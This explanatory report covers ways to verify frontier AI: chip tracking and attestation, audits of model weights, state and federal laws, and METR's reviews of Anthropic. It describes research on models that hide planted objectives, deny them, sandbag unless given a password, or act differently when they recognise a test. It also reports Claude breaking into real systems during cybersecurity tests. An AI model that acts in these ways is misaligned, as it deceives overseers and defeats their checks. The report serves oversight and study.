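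If a server in Singapore gets a chip's answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in mainland China. The owner can delay the answer but cannot speed it up, so the chip cannot seem closer than it is. A slow answer proves little, because ordinary network delay could also cause it. Answers to several servers narrow down the chip's position. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

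*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. But Google owns those chips and has no reason to deceive itself. The timing locates the secret key rather than the chip, so a smuggler who extracted the key could take the chip out of Singapore and leave a small device there to answer the server.

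### Several keys to start a run

Under multi-party authorisation, chips would begin a large training run only after receiving signatures from several governments, much as two officers must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring signatures from either all of the governments or a majority.

If every signature is required, any one government can stop a run by failing to answer, but if a majority is enough, a government may lose control over chips on its own territory. Nobody has built a prototype or worked out who would hold the keys or how long to wait for a missing signature.

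In the April 2026 taxonomy, Ansari used published literature to rate all these ideas and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. "Near-term" means that the mechanism needs engineering but no basic research.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting the site, for comparison | Available now |
| Location checks by software | Near-term |
| Attestation that builds on existing commercial enclaves | Near-term |
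| Attestation that withstands a state with physical access | Needs research |
| Location checks in tamper-resistant hardware | Needs research |
| Usage metering | Needs research |
| Guarantee processors | Needs research |
| Limits on networking built into the chip | Speculative |
| Multi-party signatures | Speculative |

### Whose chip is it?

All of this depends on a key that one party put into the chip and another may hold for years, which is a serious problem between rivals. Suppose the United States and China both use Nvidia chips and each wants to check the other. American inspectors may trust Nvidia's design, but the Chinese owner could open a chip, extract the key and sign false statements with it. Chinese inspectors would have the same worry about the American owner, and the US government might also pressure Nvidia into keeping copies of the keys. If China used its own chips instead,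 American inspectors would have to worry about both the owner and the manufacturer.

The worry about physical access is well founded. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of commercial secure processors, either reading or interfering with what was inside. Ansari describes a series of failures in SGX, Intel's early enclave technology, and Schnabl and colleagues cite more recent attacks on enclaves. Manufacturers can fix some of these flaws with new firmware, and since the measurements include the firmware, a verifier can reject any chip that lacks the fix. A flaw in the chip's circuits, or in cryptography built into them, may require a new chip.

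The supervised state has its own reasons to refuse these mechanisms. A guarantee processor monitors everything the chip does, so a hidden flaw in the processor could leak the weights. A chip that stops working without a licence gives whoever issues the licences power over another country's AI industry. Ansari expects many states to find remote shutdown unacceptable and calls their objection political rather than technical.

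Since nobody can make tampering impossible, one answer is to make it detectable, much as nuclear inspectors do with seals. This works well against large violations. If a secret run of 10^26 FLOP used 29,000 altered chips at a site with 100,000, and inspectors examined ten at random, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.71^10, or about 97%. If the altered chips were scattered among 20 million around the world, inspectors would have to examine about 2,100 for a 95% chance. Both figures assume that an inspector can recognise an altered chip. Petrie and colleagues think that enclosures that show tampering well enough could take several years to develop.

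Open designs address the worry about the manufacturer. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the guarantee processor on OpenTitan or Caliptra, published designs for the part of a chip that holds the keys and checks the firmware. Experts from any country can check these designs for backdoors. They must then take some finished chips apart to confirm that the factory followed the design. The AI chip's own design would remain secret, but its maker would no longer be the one vouching for its behaviour.

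Another possibility is to run the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. Anyone who trusts one of the manufacturers can then believe the result. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that this weakens confidentiality, because a single broken enclave can leak the weights or the questions.

Devices outside the chip, such as network taps, avoid most of the dispute because each side can supply its own. For rivals, these devices look like the better basis for verification, with attestation as extra evidence. A regulator checking a domestic company can usually trust the chip's manufacturer, so enclaves are already useful in that setting for tests on models small enough to fit inside them.

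### Chips already sold

New safeguards don't by themselves cover the roughly 20 million frontier AI chips that companies already own. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip governance mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work started now, they would be in wide use sometime between 2032 and 2034.

Older chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power as companies buy newer ones, but they do not get slower, and more efficient training methods will let them produce better models.

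*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers modifications to existing equipment as well as new chips. The easiest modification is a firmware update, which could add location checks, for example. Chips like the H100 already accept only correctly signed firmware. But an owner with something to hide can decline to install the update, so it helps only if a verifier knows about the chip and can demand a current attestation.

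Retrofitted hardware would be harder to avoid. Technicians could seal a server in an enclosure and put a monitoring device on its connections without changing the chip's circuits. They would have to visit each site, so this approach would again require inspectors and a chip registry.

### What Congress is considering

American lawmakers took up chip security because of smuggling to China, not because of limits on AI training. The main bill is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced in May 2025. A House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) and the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). The budget office expected the Commerce Department to need the equivalent of ten extra staff, at a cost of $12 million up to 2031.

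The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the tracking rules that month as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview and notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia has a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. According to *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Nvidia's chief executive told senators on December 3 that the company had deployed the tool to help detect smuggling.

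In June, Huizenga proposed adding a version of the bill to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced AI chips that go abroad or change hands there. On-site audits, location checks by timed signals and periodic "attestations" would all count. These attestations are statements by a reliable company that it still has all its chips, not signatures from the chips themselves.

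The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch or any location check that needs physical changes to a chip, and it exempts chips in the United States. Even with full compliance, the US government would learn where exported chips are but not what they are computing. A foreign government would learn nothing about American data centres. The main requirement would seem not to cover chips already abroad unless someone moves or sells them, although the department could still check their location.

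Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing objected in July to plans to add three chip-control measures to the defence bill. The bill text a senior House Republican released on December 8 contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The House had not yet voted on it.

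Foster wants to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect. That would bring Congress much closer to the licensing mechanisms that Ansari thinks still need research.

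## What can an auditor learn from the weights themselves?

Suppose an auditor has a complete copy of a model's weights, and a hash commitment confirms that it is the right file. To learn how the model behaves, the auditor still has to run it, examine its intermediate computations, train it further, or compare its weights with those of other models, because nobody can tell how a model behaves by reading billions of numbers.

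### What each kind of access adds

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. It separately considers information about how the developer made the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access to this information "outside-the-box."

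| Access | What the auditor can do | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Abilities and faults that the right question brings out |
| Grey-box | See the probability of each possible next token and some activations; fine-tune the model on chosen data | More precise measurements, and abilities that questions alone do not bring out |
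| White-box | See and change all activations; fine-tune by any method | Attacks on the model's inner workings, and a chance to look for causes |
| Training information | Study the data, the methods and the developer's own test results | Clues to what the model may have learned and where to look |

Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes a text. Unlike the weights, they change with every input.

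Black-box tests can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test is hard to interpret because the auditor may have prompted the model badly or the model may have refused to answer. Auditors also can't try more than a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they will probably miss the trigger for a backdoor. Short access periods make these problems worse. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that evaluators with three weeks or less can seldom design new tests.

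Further training is a stronger way to draw out hidden abilities. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, but knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may therefore still know a good deal about them. An auditor can fine-tune it to find out what a thief could get from the same weights.

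The training data helps an auditor judge whether the model ever had the chance to learn something. Some developers filter out dangerous material before training. Casper and colleagues describe filters that greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks and one that didn't work, so an auditor should test the model as well as read the list of what was excluded.

Auditors can do all of this without the developer handing over the weights file. They can work on site or study activations through an interface to the developer's servers.

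### The search for a planted objective

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a model. They planted one in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and gave the model to four teams who did not know what the objective was.

The objective involved reward models, the AI graders in reinforcement learning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes training data that included documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal this. An auditor might easily notice the chocolate in recipes, but it was hard to discover that dozens of odd habits had a single cause, the model's knowledge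 of what graders supposedly reward.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reports that teams with interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, did much better than a team that had no access to the training data. Access to the data seems to have mattered most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task depended on it, and the data did contain documents that practically spelled out the answer. A real model with a bad objective may not have been trained on any such documents.

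Human teams can play this game only once, so later experiments used AI agents as auditors. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The agents needed two tools, a search engine for the training data and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into recurring patterns. But the autoencoder helped only if researchers had trained it on the same fictional documents, so it may have been little more than an indirect way of searching them.

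### Putting activations into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried to find the objective without the training data. Their tool, a natural language autoencoder, consists of two modified copies of the model under audit. The first turns an activation into a short description in English. The second is trained to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to an accurate reconstruction, so a description that leaves out something important should score badly. Both copies start from the model's own weights, so an auditor with only black-box access cannot build the tool.

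Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that AI auditors using such an autoencoder found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. That is progress, but an auditor that fails about six times out of seven cannot clear a model. Searching the training data was still very effective where it was possible. Auditors did better with only the pre-training data than with all the training data, because they tended to assume that the problem came from later training and looked there first.

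Anthropic has since used the tool on models it was preparing to release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the tool found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned.

The descriptions can also be wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the text. An auditor can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but can't check a description of the model's reasoning the same way. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims about the text by rewarding accurate ones late in training.

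They had less success determining why a model did something, which auditors often need to know. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and used the descriptions to judge whether the hint had caused each wrong answer. Neither their improvements nor training beyond the early stages helped. Activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Bazzani and Mossing cite a 2026 experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which several tools of this kind predicted the effect of changing a prompt no better than the transcript alone.

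*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives a theoretical limit. The activation contains no more information than the transcript about anything the transcript settles, and the description contains no more than the activation. The tool can make such a fact easier to notice but cannot add to the evidence for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the more practical problem that researchers can confirm the tool has found a hidden objective only when they planted the objective themselves.

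### How often do audits succeed?

Results from a single model prove little, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was also trained not to admit it. An AI auditor made 16 attempts to identify each model's behaviour with each set of tools, with up to ten guesses per attempt.

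| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with no chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The auditor supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| The auditor alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three successful methods used a second AI model to produce a wide variety of prompts. These methods do not require access to the model's internals, but they cannot be used through an ordinary chat window. Tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on the models with the most effective training against confessing. The auditor sometimes ignored useful tools or followed false leads, such as when the "honesty" adjustment made models confess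 to faults they did not have.

The auditor in these tests was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger model might use the same tools better. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise on their own, because narrow fine-tuning tends to leave clear traces. Even so, the average success rate on the hardest group was only 22.2%.

A separate problem is that a model may hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test, which is called sandbagging. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could detect this in a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which performed below their real ability unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors had 160 person-hours to question the models and study their activations. They classified one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagging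 model and wrongly flagging the three models that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly.

Training on a single correct example of the test task was, however, enough to restore the sandbaggers' full performance. It also improved some honest models, so it did not reliably show which models were sandbagging. That hardly matters to a regulator who mainly wants to know what a model can do, because the auditor can train every model on a few examples and measure the result without deciding whether any of them was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues caution that models with passwords may be easier to restore than ones that sandbag for reasons of their own. The example also has to come from the test task itself, since training on other tasks did not work.

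### Do weights reveal their history?

Weights can provide good evidence that two models are related. This matters if a developer presents a model as new when it began as a stolen or undeclared one. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares two weight files without running either model.

Each block in a typical language model adds a correction to the values passing through it. Thakur and Khoury multiply a block's weight matrices together to get one square matrix, M, and split it into two parts:

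M = (t ÷ d) × I + E

Here d is the number of rows in M, t is the sum of the entries on its diagonal, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Independently trained models have similar first parts, so only the remainder, E, gives information about ancestry. The test measures how closely the two models' remainders align in each block, then averages the results across blocks. Identical models score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0.

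Thakur and Khoury scored the similarity between Llama 2's weights and those of ten public models of the same shape. Two ordinary fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99. CodeLlama, a descendant with much more training on computer code, scored 0.336. The seven unrelated models scored below 0.001. Someone could try to disguise a stolen model by reordering and rescaling its internal units without changing its answers. These changes badly weakened a simpler comparison of weights but did not affect this score.

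The formal guarantee is weaker than those numbers suggest. The test declares two models related if their score is higher than that of every unrelated model in a comparison group. With n unrelated models, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be at most 1 ÷ (n + 1), which is one in eight for a group of seven. The test also needs both models' weight files, works only on models of matching depth and width, and cannot show which model came first. It misses distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on an older one's answers. Distilled models scored about 0.002, because they learn the older model's behaviour without inheriting its weights.

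*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) used other tests on the weights to confirm that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2-70B. Without the suspect model's weights, an auditor can check whether its answers match the original's more often than those of unrelated models do, as in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025). *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) instead looks for traces of the order in which the original model was trained on its data. This method requires the original developer to disclose at least part of that order, and it can require a great deal of text from the suspect model.

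The amount of computing behind a model is much harder to recover. For pre-training, a common estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × weights used per token × number of training tokens

The file shows how many weights a model has but not how many tokens it trained on. A model with 200 billion weights needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 5 trillion tokens, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Training on 20 trillion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the finished file is the same size. An auditor can't reliably infer the number of tokens from the model's quality, because training methods keep improving. Reinforcement learning makes compute even harder to estimate, because it uses much of its compute on attempts that can't be counted from the weights. Evidence for a claim about compute therefore has to come from training transcripts or records from the chips.

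### When the model recognises the test

An audit is meant to predict how a model will behave in ordinary use, and the prediction may fail if the model can distinguish an audit from ordinary use. Some models write in their reasoning that a scenario looks like a test, and others may detect this without writing it down. Anthropic's descriptions of activations showed signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would do damage while writing code, the figure was 16%, although the model never mentioned a test.

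These percentages are rough because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any one of them showed awareness. They therefore recommend using the results only to compare one test with another. As expected, more realistic prompts gave equal or lower rates in all eleven tests they rewrote. Adjusting the activations away from a pattern associated with testing, which requires white-box access, also lowered the rate.

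Awareness of being tested seems to affect behaviour in at least some models. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. The tasks may have differed in other ways, so awareness was not necessarily the cause. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that test results can be wrong in either direction, since a model might also behave worse in a simulation, where its actions have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness the researchers measured.

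When training certain simple kinds of model, a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even given the complete weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in 2022 under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### Are behavioural tests enough for regulators?

Seth and Sankarapu's position paper, published in May 2026, argues that regulators rely on behavioural tests to prove things such tests cannot prove. These tests work well for showing that a model has an ability or for measuring its bias. But a model that hides a bad objective throughout testing produces the same results as one without such an objective, so more tests of the same kind will not distinguish them.

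Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of internal evidence, at first in voluntary trials. The first comes from probes, simple classifiers that look for a property in the model's activations. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The second comes from disabling parts of the model to see which ones a behaviour depends on. The third comes from comparing the model before and after safety training. They think some of this analysis could already run inside secure enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not for the largest models.

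Seth and Sankarapu consider the strongest objection to be that internal evidence might turn out just as fragile as behavioural evidence. The experiments on planted behaviours partly support this objection. Probes also produced false alarms in the sandbagging game, where another team was trying to fool them. Seth and Sankarapu reply that three independent kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that regulators should narrow their claims if the trials fail. The objection weakens the case for their remedy, but it doesn't make behavioural tests more reliable.

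AI control offers a better reply. This field tries to keep a model from doing serious harm whether or not it has bad objectives. A developer can limit what the model has access to, monitor its actions and require human approval for risky ones. The regulator can then check those restrictions without determining whether the model has hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu answer that laws often concern the model itself. That is true, but it could equally be a reason to change the laws. The main weakness of control is that it protects only while the restrictions hold. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without those restrictions, so regulators would still need to know what the model is capable of.

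### What access to the weights can settle

| Claim about a model | Can an auditor with the weights settle it? |
|---|---|
| It can perform a dangerous task | Yes, if it succeeds, with further training if necessary |
| It cannot perform the task | No, though failure after serious attempts is useful evidence |
| It shares ancestry with another model | Usually, if the auditor has both files and they are compatible |
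| No one distilled it from another model | No |
| Its training stayed below a compute limit | No, this takes records of the run |
| Its training left out certain data | No, although tests may show knowledge that came from such data |
| It has no hidden objective or backdoor | No, and adding the training data does not guarantee an answer |

Regulators can make some of the unverifiable claims checkable by specifying how much testing the auditor must do. For example, although nobody can certify that a model is unable to help design a pathogen, an auditor can certify that it still scored below a set level after specialists fine-tuned it on an agreed set of examples for an agreed time.

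## What do today's laws and audits let an outsider check?

Auditors need access to a model's weights to test them, and few laws help them get it. California and New York make large developers publish their safety policies. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire auditors. The EU can demand access to a model, but normally asks for documents first. The most thorough outside checks so far have been at a company's invitation.

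### Published promises in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also summarise for the state the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

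The law does not require anyone to audit these statements. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no inspector has a routine right to see weights or training records, so the state would probably learn of a false statement from a whistleblower or an accident. The law's compute threshold is also a weakness. If most of the 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, as Kaplan reports, the law does not seem to require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases them, though Anthropic does so anyway.

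New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, doesn't require an outside audit either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

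### Licensed auditors in Illinois and Congress

Illinois legislators went further with SB 315, which they had passed by June 2026. The bill has auditors check whether a company follows its own safety framework, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A company that promises little in its framework therefore faces a narrower audit. The auditor would have reason to examine the weights only if the framework contained a promise about them, such as a promise to protect them from theft.

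The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released as a discussion draft in June, would require every frontier developer to hire an "independent verification organization" for regular audits. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, would license these organisations. The auditor would judge both whether the company was following its precautions and whether they were adequate for catastrophic risks, and would recommend changes if they fell short.

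The newsletter Transformer read the draft as allowing a company to ignore the recommendations, but a Trahan aide told it that the version introduced in Congress would make them binding. Binding recommendations would give a private auditor much of a regulator's power over the company that hired it, so it would matter a great deal how strictly the government licensed auditors.

The draft would also block state laws on AI model development for three years, probably including Illinois's audit requirement. Safety groups disagreed about whether the rest of the bill justified this. House Democrats signalled strong opposition and Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical, so Transformer expected the bill to fail.

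### What the EU can ask for

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, so it covers many models below California's threshold. Developers must keep technical documentation, including the amount of computing used and information about the training data, and provide it on request.

Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. If the documents leave doubts, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the developer's servers or other suitable technical means, including source code. The provision doesn't mention weights, and a developer would surely argue that supervised access was enough. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million,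 whichever is higher, and refusing access is itself grounds for a fine.

This is the strongest power of its kind, but it works more like an investigation than a routine audit, because someone has to suspect a problem first. For example, the scientific panel of 60 experts that the Commission appointed in mid-2026 can alert the Office to a risky model.

Companies remain responsible for much of the regular checking. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) examines the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many leading developers have signed. The code requires each signatory to assign responsibility for checking its risk management and to report the results to its board. The company chooses whether insiders or outsiders do the checking.

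### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of supervision that each company should have: controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor who checks them again, and a board committee that receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure problems are fixed.

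The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that fails its audit would have to answer to its own board.

In early December the companies agreed to a set of dates, according to a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

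The auditors may therefore start work before they have standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The published commitments also don't specify whether an auditor can see weights or training records. Unless the companies agree on common terms, each auditor's contract with the company will determine this access.

### What METR could learn from one report

Anthropic's dealings with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, give the best idea of what such an audit might produce. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the previous report rated this risk "very low".

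Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, that training is very unlikely to have made them severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone noticing, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if it had.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". They didn't test the models or inspect weights or training records for the review. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and METR didn't change its conclusions.

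METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. It attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so its endorsement will weaken as the models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

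Anthropic left some examples out of the published report. Those examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outside readers would probably have formed too favourable a view of an important safeguard. METR could warn them of this without disclosing the examples, which is a benefit of letting an outsider read the full version.

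A careful reader can also catch mistakes. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's previous report in May and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey was part of the evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

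### More access and more redactions

METR's next assessment went much deeper. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between August 12 and October 29, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and was not given the chance.

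The extra access gave METR important information that the public didn't have. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

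METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving by October. Most of its team thought progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Readers can do little to narrow that range because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR, the company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say where the redactions affected its conclusions.

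Anthropic let METR publish everything it wrote after seeing a single document, but when METR saw far more, the public got METR's verdict without most of the best evidence. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a competitor would want details of how to speed up research. But withholding that evidence means deeper audits may leave the public relying more on the auditor's judgement. A regulator with its own right to the unredacted evidence would not have this problem.

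Anthropic has also offered METR closer access. On October 15, while METR was still working on this assessment, Anthropic announced that it would give six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and almost the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. The Japanese article *Anthropic gives six METR evaluators employee-level access* (Akinai, 2026) reports that Anthropic will have no veto over the risk analysis they publish. The arrangement is voluntary and covers only Anthropic.

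### How much assurance is that?

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote outside audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 is an audit of limited length and access, close to the outside evaluations that companies already commission. At each higher level, the auditor gets deeper access and takes less on trust. Level 4 is continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, and would be reliable enough to support a treaty.

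METR's October review belongs at level 1 at best, since the reviewers read one document. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier, broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies could escape control. The pilot covered only one month, so it also fits the lowest level fairly well. The six METR staff inside Anthropic could plausibly reach level 2. No current practice comes near level 4, because METR has had to rely on material that a company agreed to provide.

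Gomez and colleagues found in late 2025 that outside checks mostly covered narrow technical questions, such as whether a model could help with a cyberattack. They saw little evidence of independent checks on whether companies followed their own safety frameworks, or on how they used powerful models internally before release. The White House accord could fill part of that gap, since its auditors are supposed to examine a company's controls. Controls change more slowly than models, so findings about them should stay valid for longer.

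Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, doubts that the field is ready for audits of this kind. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She would like companies to publish more of their evidence so that researchers can develop such standards. The METR reviews support her point, because "the risk is low" is a judgement, and careful people can read the same evidence and disagree.

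The objection is weaker against claims about weights and training. There is a definite answer to whether a file is the model that testers examined, or whether a training run stayed below 10^25 FLOP. A protocol for auditing weights would have to start with these questions, but METR's reviews of Anthropic addressed others.

### Records that nobody thought to hand over

Even an honest company may not know what its records contain. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems, and found three. The search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed these transcripts in August while gathering material to send to METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that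 followed, through 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious and found no other incident as serious.

METR's involvement helped here, but only by luck. If the staff had sent only the transcripts from the first search, METR could have read them all without learning that others existed. To notice that a record is missing, a reviewer needs some independent idea of which records should exist.

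The same problem applies to whole models. Dave Kasten, a policy commentator quoted in Transformer, pointed out that Anthropic's staff had been using a powerful model called Mythos for about a month before the US government knew of it. California's law requires summaries of the risks from internal use, but the company writes them. Neither that law nor the White House accord requires anyone to compare a company's chips with the models it has declared.

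Financial auditors handle a similar difficulty by asking a client's bank to confirm the client's balances. An AI auditor could ask cloud providers how many chip-hours a developer used and compare the total with the work the developer declared. This would miss computing obtained elsewhere, but it would give the auditor at least one figure that did not come from the developer.

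## What would a mandatory weights-audit protocol need?

To audit weights routinely, a regulator would have to combine several methods, because no single one can show which model a developer has, how the developer made it and what is running on its servers today. Nobody has published a complete procedure for this, so the eleven steps below draw on several published proposals. Ideas and figures from those proposals are credited to their sources. The rest, including the order of the steps, is an attempt to fill the gaps between them.

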